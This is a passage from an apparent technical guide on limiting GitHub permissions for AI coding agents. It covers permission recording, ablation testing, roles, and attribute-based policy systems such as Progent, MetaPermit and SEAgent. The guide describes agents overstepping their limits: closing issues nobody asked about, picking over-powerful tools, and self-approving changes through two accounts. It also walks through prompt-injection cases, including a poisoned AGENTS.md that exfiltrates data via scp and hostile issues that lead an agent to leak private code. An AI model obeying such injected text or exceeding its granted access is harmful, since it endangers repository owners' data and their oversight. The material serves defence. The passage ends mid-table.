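The simplest method is to watch a job run and record which permissions it uses. GitHub publishes two tools for this, Monitor and Advisor. Monitor installs a proxy (a program that relays network requests and can inspect them) on the machine that runs the job. It records the job's requests to GitHub's API and lists the permissions they required. Advisor combines the lists from several runs. The workflow's author copies the combined list into the permissions block and can then remove both tools.

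Translating requests into permissions is mostly mechanical. A `GET` request for a repository's pull requests needs `pull-requests: read`, for instance, and a `POST` request to create a deployment needs `deployments: write`. If $U_i$ is the set of permissions the job used in run $i$, the recommendation after $k$ runs is

$$\hat{N}_k = U_1 \cup U_2 \cup \dots \cup U_k.$$

More runs can fill gaps in this estimate. But they can never remove a permission that an earlier run used unnecessarily.

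The gaps come from paths that the job rarely takes. Moazen and colleagues describe a component that lists changed files. When a pull request starts the workflow, the component gets the list from GitHub's API and needs `pull-requests: read`. When a push starts the workflow, the component can compare versions with Git and needs no API permission. If an author records only runs started by pushes, the resulting permissions block will be too narrow for pull requests.

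GitHub warns that it is hard to find every permission a complicated workflow needs. If a job takes some path in 5% of its runs, the chance that 20 recorded runs all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Suppose the agent in the running example works inside a workflow job, and the user records it fixing ten failing builds in A. All ten have simple code errors, so Monitor recommends write access to contents and pull requests. The eleventh build fails because of a package in GitHub's registry, which the agent can't inspect because the token lacks `packages: read`.

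An ordinary job runs the same code each time, but an agent may handle the same fault differently on each run. For example, it might read the failed job's log through the API on one run, which requires `actions: read`, and rerun the tests locally without opening the log on the next. The recorded list of permissions therefore depends partly on which approach the agent chose.

A recording can also include permissions the task doesn't need. If the agent closed an old issue without being asked during one of the ten fixes, Monitor would recommend `issues: write`. It would also recommend any permissions the agent used because of a prompt injection. Yang and colleagues found that agents often choose more powerful tools than they need, so someone should review an agent's recorded permissions before treating them as its requirements.

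Moazen and colleagues report two further quirks. Advisor leaves out permissions for reading public data, so its recommendation for A could stop working if the user made A private. It also counts requests that a job made with a personal token, so it may recommend permissions that the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't need.

### Learning and enforcing permissions for each step

Granite records permissions separately for each step of a job and can then enforce them. Moazen and colleagues built it by modifying the version of the runner (the program that executes jobs) that owners can install on their own machines.

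Many reusable components are written in JavaScript, and for these Granite replaces the functions that make network requests with versions that check each request first. Granite runs composite components, which bundle shell commands and other steps, in an isolated container and sends their traffic through a proxy. In both cases, a verifier uses the request's method and address to work out which permission it needs, then compares that permission with the component's policy file. The verifier blocks any request that exceeds the policy or that it doesn't recognise.

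In learning mode, Granite reports which permissions each step used so that a developer can review them and write a policy. In enforcement mode, it applies the policies. The step in the formatting job that lists changed files could then read pull requests but not approve them, even though the job's token allows both.

Moazen and colleagues tried Granite on 61 jobs from 20 of the most popular repositories. With both the ordinary runner and Granite, 55 jobs succeeded and six failed because they needed secrets for outside services. Granite's list of permissions for each job matched Advisor's, after allowing for Advisor's two quirks. One of the researchers spent 16 hours finding the events that start all of these jobs, which gives some idea of the work needed to record every path.

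These compatibility runs used learning mode, so they don't show that the jobs keep working once Granite starts blocking requests. To test enforcement, Moazen and colleagues put malicious code into a component in each of ten jobs. All ten attacks worked under GitHub's normal permissions, and Granite blocked all of them. The attacks misused the job's token from inside the component. The researchers left token theft out of scope, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who sends the token to another machine and uses it there.

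Granite added an average of 2.42 seconds (14%) to JavaScript components and 4.92 seconds (94%) to composite ones. Moazen and colleagues report an overall average overhead of 55%, or 3.67 seconds. This is roughly the midpoint of the two averages, so it gives the five composite components they timed as much weight as the ten JavaScript ones. Downloading the repository's code went from 0.86 to 1.36 seconds, while a component that checks links went from about 10 seconds to more than 25. A delay of a few seconds would probably matter little to an agent that spends several minutes on a build fix, but the agent might make many more requests than these components do, which could lengthen the delay.

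For the build fix, Granite would mainly help by limiting the other steps in the job. The agent's step could have write access to contents while the steps that install software have none. Granite would limit the agent itself less, because the agent's policy stays the same for every task and lets it write to the repository even while it is only reading logs to find the fault. If learning mode missed a permission the agent needs, enforcement mode will block the agent partway through a repair. Granite monitors JavaScript and composite components, so the user would also have to package the agent as one of these.

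Repository A is also public, and Granite only works on the owner's own machine. Koishybayev and colleagues point out that GitHub strongly discourages using one's own machine for public repositories whose workflows run on pull requests, because a stranger's pull request could run code on it. The user would have to weigh this new risk against the benefit of narrower permissions.

### Removing one permission at a time

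Both recording methods show what an agent used, whereas *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what it needs by removing a permission and checking whether the task still succeeds. The paper applies this test to the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. An attacker who can edit such a file can add instructions that lead the agent to seek access unrelated to the user's task.

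In the Aletheia example, the user asks the agent to rename a function. The instruction file tells the agent to first upload an archive to an outside server using the file-copying program `scp`. A language model translates this instruction into permissions to read the archive, run `scp` and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with all three permissions, then three more times, removing a different one each time. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent always sees the full instructions. If the renamed function passes its tests when the agent can't connect to the server, the task didn't need that permission.

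Let $C$ be the full configuration and $C^{-p}$ the one without permission $p$. Let $Y$ and $Y^{-p}$ be the code that the agent produces in each, and $A(C)$ the set of operations that $C$ allows. Aletheia marks $p$ as unnecessary if

$$\text{Pass}(Y) \;\wedge\; \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \;\wedge\; A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C).$$

The last condition is that removing a permission reduces the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file proves nothing if another permission covers the whole directory. Likewise, withholding `contents: read` on repository A might prove nothing, because A is public. Testing $n$ permissions takes $n + 1$ runs.

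Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, a complete test took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But Shi and colleagues used only one model and one task, renaming a function. The attacks involved requests unrelated to that task, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The low false-alarm count may be partly due to the basic access that every run kept, since Aletheia can't flag a permission that this access already covers.

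Aletheia restricts files, programs and network connections in a sandbox, and Shi and colleagues did not test GitHub permissions. The procedure should carry over to tokens, because an app can request a token with any subset of its permissions. Suppose that the software in the running example starts the build fix with these four:

```json
{
  "contents": "write",
  "pull_requests": "write",
  "actions": "read",
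  "workflows": "write"
}
```

A full test takes five runs, each on a fresh copy of the repository so that the agent doesn't find a branch it pushed in an earlier run. If the fault is a typing error in the code, the run without `workflows` should succeed, and the user can drop that permission. The run without `contents` should fail because the agent can't push its fix.

Agents are unreliable, which makes a failed run hard to interpret. If the agent fixes this build in only 80% of attempts with full access, it will often fail for reasons unrelated to the missing permission. Even if the task needed none of the four permissions, at least one of the four restricted runs would fail with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, and the user would keep a permission the task doesn't need. Repeating the runs reduces this error but costs more. Shi and colleagues therefore treat only successful runs as evidence.

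Permissions can also substitute for each other. Suppose the build depends on a private library, and the agent can read the library's code either in its repository or in a published package. Removing access to either one does no harm, but removing access to both leaves the agent unable to read the code. Aletheia tests each removal against the full set of permissions, so its results don't identify a minimum set.

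A user could instead remove permissions cumulatively, leaving each one out for good if the agent succeeds without it. This also takes $n + 1$ runs and ends with a set that has worked at least once. But the result would depend on the order of removal, and a single lucky run could eliminate a permission the agent usually needs.

The choice of tests matters just as much. If the only test is whether the build passes, the run without `pull_requests: write` might succeed because the agent pushes its repair straight to the main branch. The method would then mark that permission as unnecessary, although the pull request lets a person check the change. To avoid this, the user has to protect the main branch or have the tests check for a pull request.

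Even a perfect result applies only to the task that the user tested. Testing each removal requires a full run of the agent, so it makes sense to record a few fixes first, review the list by hand, and test only the permissions that could do serious damage. When in doubt, the user should leave a permission out, because a missing permission causes an error if the agent needs it, while one that is too broad causes no error and can go unnoticed for years.

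## What do roles do well for agents, and where do they fall short?

An owner who knows which permissions an agent needs still has to grant them and keep track of them as the number of agents and repositories grows. Companies have long used role-based access control (RBAC) to handle this problem for employees, and agents can hold roles too. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "reviewer", then assigns the role instead of granting each permission separately.

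### The standard model

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines RBAC in terms of users, roles, permissions and sessions. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the proposal became an American industry standard in 2004.

A role is a job function in an organisation. A permission is approval to perform an operation on an object, such as pushing to repository A. User assignment, $UA$, is a set of user-role pairs, and permission assignment, $PA$, is a set of permission-role pairs. A user can have many roles, and a role can have many users and many permissions.

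During a session, a user activates some or all of the roles that $UA$ gives them. If $\text{active}(s)$ is the set of roles active in session $s$, the system allows operation $op$ on object $obj$ exactly when

$$\exists\, r \in \text{active}(s) \;\text{ such that }\; \big((op, obj),\, r\big) \in PA.$$

An agent can use a permission only if at least one of its active roles holds it. Suppose an agent has one role for reading repository A and another for writing to it. If only the reading role is active while the agent summarises issues, a push to A fails, even though the agent may activate the writing role later. Ferraiolo and colleagues limit "user" to human beings for simplicity, but say the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

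Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. For example, a supervisor can inherit a clerk's permissions, so the administrator doesn't have to list them twice.

Separation of duty prevents one user from combining roles that conflict. In the static form, an administrator chooses a set of roles and a number $n$ of at least 2, and the system blocks any assignment that would give a user $n$ or more roles from the set. If the set contains "request spending" and "approve spending" and $n = 2$, nobody can hold both roles.

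In the dynamic form, a user may hold the conflicting roles but cannot activate $n$ or more of them in one session. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also qualified as a cashier supervisor, the person who acknowledges corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the cashier must first drop the cashier role, which means closing the drawer.

### GitHub's five roles

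According to GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019), GitHub's only repository roles were once read, write and admin, so a team that needed anything beyond reading had to get full permission to change the source code. GitHub added Triage and Maintain as intermediate roles.

An organisation can now give each member, team or outside collaborator one of five roles in a repository. Each role includes all the permissions of the one before it. The table, based on GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, lists the main permissions each role adds.

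| Role | What an agent gains |
|---|---|
| Read | Read code and workflow runs, open issues, comment, send pull requests from a fork |
| Triage | Label, assign and close anyone's issues and pull requests |
| Write | Push, approve and merge pull requests, edit and run workflows, change the secrets that workflows use, publish releases and packages |
| Maintain | Change some repository settings, push to branches under GitHub's older branch protection |
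| Admin | Manage access, rulesets and deploy keys, merge into protected branches without an approving review, delete the repository |

In the running example, the agent needs only Read to summarise issues and diagnose the failed build. It needs Write to push the repair to a branch in A, but Write also lets it merge its own pull request, rewrite the workflows and replace their secrets, none of which the repair normally requires. Moving from Triage to Write is therefore the riskiest step for a coding agent, and the one it is most likely to need.

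Custom roles don't solve this problem. Organisations on GitHub Enterprise Cloud can create them, but GitHub's *About custom repository roles* explains that each one starts from an existing role and can only add permissions, so an owner cannot create a role with all the permissions of Write except merging. This would be easy in the NIST model, where an administrator can build a role from any set of permissions.

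A token can remove some of what the role allows, such as editing workflow files, but the role still limits what the agent can do if someone later replaces that token with a broader one.

These roles exist only in organisations. If repository A belongs to a personal account, the user in the running example would have to rely on tokens or move A into an organisation.

### Five tiers for coding agents

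Roles can also limit the tools an agent has on the developer's own machine. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes a system called Rel(AI)Build that does this for agents in editors and command-line products such as Cursor and Claude Code. Each agent has a definition file containing its instructions, the tools it may use and one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Shell commands |
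|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploration and review | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Scanning and documentation | Read everywhere, write only in declared paths | No |
| Operations | Git, builds and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's definition when someone installs it. If a scribe's file lists a shell tool, installation fails with an error and the agent never runs. The check is ordinary code that compares two lists and uses no language model. Madatha argues that a component that behaves unpredictably cannot be a trustworthy control on another one.

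When a scribe tries to write a file, the system simplifies the path and checks whether it begins with a declared path. If the scribe may write only in `docs/`, the system refuses a request for `docs/../release/publish.sh` because that path simplifies to `release/publish.sh`. Repository tokens offer almost no way to restrict writes by path.

But the path check applies only to scribes, and a scribe has no shell, so it can't run tests to check whether a build fix works. An agent that fixes builds would probably have to be a specialist, which can write anywhere. Extending the path check to specialists wouldn't help much, because a shell command can change a file without using the editing tool.

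A separate blocklist applies to every tier, including orchestrators. It blocks shell commands that match patterns from past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. A blocklist only covers attacks that someone has already described, and Madatha acknowledges that this one needs regular maintenance.

Madatha tested the system on 237 agent definitions, which it translated without errors into the formats of seven products. It also caught every violation that Madatha planted:

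- 10 files altered after the system had recorded their checksums
- 15 definitions with tools outside their tier
- 20 commands and paths that matched the blocklist

Madatha acknowledges that these results show only that the checks work on inputs built to trigger them. They don't show how the system performs in real use, and Madatha did not measure whether it prevents harm or slows developers down.

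Enforcement of the tiers also depends on the product that runs the agent. Claude Code reads the list of allowed tools when a session starts and rejects calls to any others. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro have little or no enforcement of this kind, so an agent there could use a tool that its definition leaves out. A tier also doesn't narrow the permissions of the GitHub token, which a specialist may be able to use directly from the shell.

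Few projects seem to declare any limits for their agents. In 10,008 public repositories, Madatha found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, compared with a third of workflow files. The figure for agents is rough because the formats vary and the program that searched for permissions made mistakes.

### What roles do well

Roles reduce the number of decisions an owner has to make. If ten agents sort issues, the owner decides once what that job requires and gives all ten the same role. When the job changes, the owner edits one role instead of ten lists of permissions. If an agent moves to a different job, the owner replaces its role rather than finding and revoking each old permission.

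Roles also make access easier to audit. Under the proposed standard, every RBAC system must be able to list each role's users and each user's roles. After a suspicious merge in A, an investigator could start with the accounts that have Write or higher. Ferraiolo and colleagues made listing a role's permissions optional because many well-accepted products could not do it. Auditors of agents need that list too, since a role called "reviewer" might also allow merging.

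The most important advantage of roles for agents is that the model's reasoning doesn't affect the access decision. The access formula depends on the active roles and the requested operation, not on the text the agent has read or how convincing a stranger's instruction was. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent with the role DataReader could never call tools for writing or communication, even if its plan included them by mistake. The refusal is also predictable, so a developer can test it before the agent starts work.

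If the agent in the running example had Read in A and D and no role in the 48 private repositories, the attack through D's issues would fail when the agent first tried to open a private repository. Giving the agent Read in all 50 repositories would not stop the attack, because GitHub's Read role also lets its holder open issues and send pull requests from a fork. The agent could read private code and publish it in D. DataReader would block the publishing step. To get the same protection on GitHub, an owner would need to give the agent a token with read-only permissions or no access to the private repositories.

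A role limits only the agent's permissions $P$, so its effective authority $E$ can still be much larger.

### One job, many tasks

A role describes a job, and an employee's job may stay the same for years. But an agent's needs can change several times in an afternoon, as in the running example. If the agent has Write throughout, it can change A while it reads text that strangers wrote.

An owner could try to match roles to tasks more closely by creating a separate role for each repository and level of access. With 50 repositories and three levels (reading, writing and administration), this makes

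$$50 \times 3 = 150$$

roles. They can fit a task very well. If a build fix requires writing to A and reading a private library, L, the agent can activate the roles "write A" and "read L" together and get exactly that access, which a single GitHub token can't match.

Someone has to maintain 150 roles and decide which ones each agent gets. Merging roles makes this work manageable but again gives agents more access than they need. If the owner divides the 50 repositories into $g$ equal groups and creates three roles for each group, there are $3g$ roles, and an agent working on one repository gets access to $50/g - 1$ others. For example, using ten groups instead of one raises the number of roles from three to 30 and reduces the number of extra repositories each agent can access from 49 to four.

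GitHub avoids the worst of this because it defines a role separately from where it applies. GitHub's *Enterprise organizations can now create custom repository roles* (2021) describes how an organisation owner defines a role once and repository administrators assign it in each repository. So three definitions are enough for all 50 repositories. But an administrator still has to choose a level for the agent in each repository and change it whenever the task changes. They will probably choose the highest level the agent ever needs and leave it there.

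A company could instead define roles by type of task, such as "label issues" or "repair builds", but GitHub limits the number of custom roles. GitHub's *Enterprises can create organization roles for use across their enterprise* (2025) gives the limit as 20 for each account and type of role. That should be enough to cover a company's common jobs, but not to create a new role for every user request.

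Sessions offer a partial solution, since an agent can hold many roles and activate only the ones it needs. However, the proposed standard lets users activate their own roles. The activation function checks that the user has the role and owns the session, but doesn't require a reason. If the agent controls activation, an injected instruction to write to A can also lead it to activate the writing role. Activating roles only as needed would still prevent some accidents. To stop attacks, software outside the model has to control activation, and that software needs a way to determine which role the task requires.

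### Roles as the outer limit

Supporters of roles can reply that this expects too much of a role. Del Rosario and colleagues propose using a role to limit what an agent may ever do, and setting a narrower limit within it for each step. The agent may then use a tool only if both its role and its current step allow it.

Del Rosario and colleagues illustrate the inner limit with CrewAI, a framework for building systems of several agents. A developer gives each agent a list of tools and can give each task a shorter one. A financial agent might have one tool for looking up prices and another for making trades, but get only the first for a market research task. If the developer gives the task no list, even by oversight, the agent keeps all its tools. By their account, the task's list overrides the agent's own, so a mistake in it could give the agent a tool it was never supposed to have, which a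 role would prevent.

They wrote in 2025 that CrewAI did not yet support such roles, and they offer no measurements of how well the combination works. In their example, the planner, a language model that divides the work into steps, chooses the role for each step, and the system then checks the tools against that role. Nothing in the example stops the planner from choosing a more powerful role than the step needs.

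Having the planner finish its plan before the agent reads any untrusted text reduces the risk that hostile text will influence which role the planner chooses. This is difficult for a build fix, because the plan depends on what the code and logs contain. If the planner revises the plan after reading them, hostile text can still influence its choice. The set of roles places a firm outer limit on the agent's access only if a person, or software that doesn't take instructions from the model, has fixed that set in advance.

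The reply is convincing with that condition, and GitHub already has the features needed to implement it. An app's permissions can serve as the role. In the running example, they would include write access to contents and pull requests but no access to administration, deployments or workflow files. The separate tokens for diagnosis and repair can then set narrower limits within that role.

An agent's role has to cover every task the agent might get, so it will always be too broad for any one of them. A narrower limit within the role therefore provides most of the day-to-day restriction, and the role protects against mistakes in that inner limit. Attribute-based rules, which allow or deny each request based on facts about it, can be used to set the inner limit.

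### Agents that write, review and merge

Separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error requires several people to act together. Ferraiolo and colleagues add that organisations make such collusion less likely by giving the steps to people with different skills or divergent interests. In a repository, the steps are writing a change, approving it and merging it. A static rule with $n = 2$ on the roles "writer", "reviewer" and "merger" would allow each agent to hold only one of them.

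GitHub's five roles can't express that rule because Write includes all three powers. Declaring a conflict between, say, Write and Maintain wouldn't help either. Ferraiolo and colleagues exclude such conflicts between roles in the same line of a hierarchy, because anyone with the senior role automatically has the junior role's permissions.

A repository owner can separate proposing a change from approving and merging it by keeping agents below the Write role. With Read, one agent can open a pull request from a fork and another can comment on it, but neither can merge it or give an approval that a protected branch requires. A person with Write approves and merges the change, though roles don't ensure that this person reviews it carefully.

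Separation also depends on each agent having its own account, because the rule applies to users and the system identifies users only by account. Suppose one agent writes changes, another reviews them and a third merges them, all through one machine user. That account needs all three permissions, so an injected instruction that reaches any one of the agents can use all of them. A rule that bars authors from approving their own changes would also block the reviewing agent, since it shares the author's account. The owner might then turn the rule off to get work moving again.

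An agent with access to the credentials of two accounts can write a change with one and approve it with the other, and the system will record two users even though one agent did both. Separate accounts therefore protect the repository only if each agent can access its own credential and no one else's.

Even properly separated agents may not be independent. If the writer and the reviewer run on the same model and read the same hostile issue, the same sentence could mislead both. Unlike colluding employees, the agents don't need to agree on anything for this to happen. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving an agent that checks plans a different prompt or model from the planner, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. That seems sensible for reviewing code too, though they don't test it.

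For larger tasks, Rel(AI)Build will not close the specification phase until it has a record that the orchestrator passed the specification to a reviewing agent. But agents call the tool that records these handovers, and an orchestrator has unrestricted tools, so the record is weaker evidence of a review than an approval from an account the orchestrator can't use. Madatha also requires a person's approval at four points, including the final merge.

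Dynamic separation, as formally defined, applies only to the roles active in one session. An agent could write a change as "writer", end the session, start another as "reviewer" and approve the same change. This gap matters more for agents than for cashiers because an agent can start a new session with almost no effort. To prevent self-approval, the system has to compare the account trying to approve a change with the account that wrote it, and a role contains no information about who wrote a particular change.

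## What do attribute-based rules add, and what do they need in order to work?

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can base decisions on facts that a role doesn't include, such as which task an agent is working on and what it has read so far. An attribute is a named property with a value, such as a repository's visibility (public or private). A rule combines several attributes to allow or deny a request.

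### From attributes to a decision

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, wrote the standard definition for US federal agencies. An ABAC system evaluates attributes of the subject (whoever makes the request), the object (what the request concerns), the operation and, in some cases, the environment, meaning circumstances such as the time. It can be written as a function of these four:

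$$d(s, o, a, e) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}.$$

The guide's example is a rule that all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department can view heart patients' records. When a nurse joins the department, an administrator enters the nurse's new job and department, and the existing rule gives the nurse access. Nobody has to edit the rule or the patients' records. The guide describes this as one of ABAC's main benefits.

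For an agent, the more useful property is that access decisions can change between requests when an attribute changes. If the current task is an attribute, the same rules can permit different actions during the issue summary and the build fix, without a change of role. Rules can still use roles, because a role is itself an attribute.

Four parts do the work. The vendor Cyberhaven describes three of them under the names commonly used in the industry: a policy information point, a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. The fourth, a policy administration point, is where people write and store the rules. An example system from NIST has separate products for administration, decision and enforcement. For an agent on GitHub, the parts could be:

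- **Administration point:** a file of rules, stored where the agent can't write.
- **Information point:** software that looks up a repository's visibility on GitHub, the task the user set and a log of what the agent has read.
- **Decision point:** a program that evaluates the rules with those values.
- **Enforcement point:** a program between the agent's tools and GitHub, which forwards a request or refuses it.

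### A rule for the build fix

Suppose the user writes this rule for the repair in repository A:

```
allow write if
    repository == task.repository
    and branch starts with "agent/"
    and path is not under ".github/workflows/"
    and session.private_read == false
```

Here a session covers all work from the user's request until someone clears the agent's context. The last attribute becomes true when the agent reads anything from a private repository. The decision point denies every write that fails any of the four conditions.

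| Request | Repository | Branch | Path | Nothing private read | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write `src/parser.py` to `agent/fix-build` in A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Allow |
| Write `.github/workflows/build.yml` to `agent/fix-build` in A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Deny |
| Write `src/parser.py` to `agent/fix-build` in A, after reading a private repository | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Deny |

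GitHub would reject the second request anyway if the token lacked the Workflows permission. But it would treat the first and third requests the same, because they differ only in what happened earlier in the session, and a token's permissions can't depend on that.

The rule also gives the user control over ordinary file paths, which GitHub doesn't offer for public repositories. For example, the user could add a condition that protects the release scripts directory in A.

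### Limits on a whole session

A rule that checks each call separately might reasonably allow every step of the attack through D's issues, because the harm comes from combining the steps.

In 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of it may be able to make it send out private data. Removing any one of the three prevents that particular attack.

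Meta published a similar limit in October 2025 and called it the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should not work unsupervised if its task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send no data out, such as deleting a branch.

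An enforcement point can apply a limit like this by recording whether the session has read untrusted text and whether it has read private data, then refusing writes once it has read both. The rule for the build fix checks only for private data because A is a public repository where strangers write issues and some of the code, so the agent will almost always have read untrusted text by the time it tries to push.

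This limit blocks some legitimate work. If the build fails because of the private library L, the agent has to read L and then write the fix to A, which the rule doesn't allow. Splitting the job into two sessions doesn't help much. The first session could read L and write a report for the second, but the report may contain the private code.

An agent with only two of the three properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads a hostile issue and can write to A could add a backdoor to A without reading anything private. The session limit mainly protects secrets, while the other three conditions in the rule restrict what the agent can change.

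### Letting a model write the rules

The rule above suits one kind of task, but a user who gives instructions in plain language will soon ask for something else. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the arguments. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Three of the four conditions for the build fix can be written in roughly this form, assuming a tool called `write_file`:

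```
forbid write_file when path matches "^\.github/workflows/"
allow  write_file when repo == "A" and branch matches "^agent/"
```

Progent can't express the fourth, because a condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call. It could get the same effect by removing the second rule after the agent reads private data, but the model would have to propose the removal.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If it decides that an update may be needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy, $\pi'$, to replace the current one, $\pi$. An SMT solver (a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together) then checks whether

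$$\text{Allowed}(\pi') \subseteq \text{Allowed}(\pi),$$

where $\text{Allowed}(\pi)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $\pi$ permits. If this holds, the new policy permits nothing extra, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

For the build fix, the first policy might allow only reading A's code and logs. The log then shows that the fault is in `src/parser.py`, and the model proposes an expansion to allow a write to that file. If the log also contains a stranger's instruction to open the private repositories, and the model follows it, the resulting proposal is also an expansion. The solver can detect both expansions but can't determine which one the task needs, so whoever approves expansions has to do that.

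Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many of the users' tasks as before. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, both to run the agent and to write the policies.

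In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack figures are more impressive given that handicap, but the solver's check never stopped anything. The figures therefore show how well GPT-4o writes policies and provide little evidence about the guarantee against unapproved expansions. The first policy, without updates, already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

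Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defense that resembles a temporary role. A model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest, without restricting the arguments of the tools it keeps. This defense let through more attacks than Progent, and agents completed fewer tasks with it. A task may need the same tool that an attacker wants to use, such as `send_email`, and a list of tools can only allow both uses or block both.

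Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a user wouldn't often have to approve one. However, Shi and colleagues had given the agents standing permission to use non-sensitive read-only tools, which probably kept the percentage down. The user in the running example can't allow all reading, because reading is how the private code gets into the agent's context.

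### Letting a model supply the attributes

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a model differently. Their rules stay the same for every task, and the model fills in the attributes by answering five questions about each proposed tool call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk of irreversible harm or disclosure high or low?
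- Is the tool directly useful for the user's goal, a prerequisite for it, merely supportive or irrelevant?
- Does the request justify the call's arguments?

A fixed list of nine rules then determines whether the call is allowed. The first rule that matches applies, and the last rule denies any call that no earlier rule matched. The rules allow the call in eight of the 96 possible combinations of the five answers.

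In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to refund Bob, and the transaction list contains a note from an attacker telling the agent to pay Eve. Both payments use the same tool, which serves the user's goal. The model should classify the arguments of the payment to Eve as unjustified by the user's request, and one of the nine rules denies any call with unjustified arguments.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which adds longer, more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.49% of cases without a defense and in none with MetaPermit. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 2.85% to 0.08%. Ma and colleagues found that the benchmark had counted the six remaining cases as successful attacks because the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning, although the agent hadn't carried out the attack.

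AgentDyn includes a set of GitHub tasks, and there the protection was expensive. These completion rates come from runs with attacks present:

| Model | GitHub tasks completed, no defense | GitHub tasks completed, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 54% | 30% |

Two competing defenses did even worse on these tasks, with completion rates between 0% and 9%. Still, few developers would accept an agent that finishes 19% of its work instead of 69%.

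The instructions for judging arguments may be part of the reason. Under them, the model should treat a value as unjustified if it appears only in tool results and the original request doesn't make it necessary. In a build fix, the name of the broken file usually appears only in the log. The model would block the repair if it read the instruction strictly, but might let through a file name an attacker planted if it read it loosely.

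MetaPermit gave more consistent decisions than asking a model directly, but its fixed rules depend on a model's answers, which can vary between runs. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorisation queries 20 times each. The model gave the same five answers every time for only 6% of the queries. Because several combinations of answers lead to the same decision, the decision was the same every time for 42%, compared with 32% for a model that simply answered "permit" or "deny".

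### Following data from one tool to the next

Progent's rules test the arguments of a single call. MetaPermit also decides each call separately, although its model can see earlier tool results. The session condition in the build-fix rule has to refer directly to an earlier call, and neither system has rules that do this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system whose rules do. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the programs under it can't change.

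Before the agent starts, someone labels every tool with five attributes. They record whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether its output is personal. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. A rule describes a path through the graph. One of the paper's rules denies sending email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The session condition for the build fix could take the same form:

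```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:write_file
Rule A.privacy == "PERSONAL"
```

This rule denies a call to `write_file` if information could have reached it from any tool whose output is personal. The `*` stands for whatever came between the two.

Labeling tools is difficult when one tool handles both public and private data. No single privacy label is right for `read_file`, for example, because it opens files in public repository A and in the private repositories. SEAgent's rules can also test a tool's arguments, so the user could list the private repositories by name, but would have to update the list for each new one.

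SEAgent stopped every attack on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with different benchmarks, so their results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would also have blocked. On API-Bank, a set of everyday tool-use tasks, SEAgent wrongly flagged two. On a fourth benchmark, for systems of several agents, Ji and colleagues left the tools unlabelled and didn't enforce the rules.

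The question matters because another of their rules denies any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows untrusted external input. An agent fixing a build in A reads issues, code and logs that strangers may have influenced, then pushes its changes. If the user labelled the tools accurately, this rule would block nearly every build fix.

| System | Source of the rules | Source of the attributes | If no rule matches | Successful attacks, without and with the system |
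|---|---|---|---|---|
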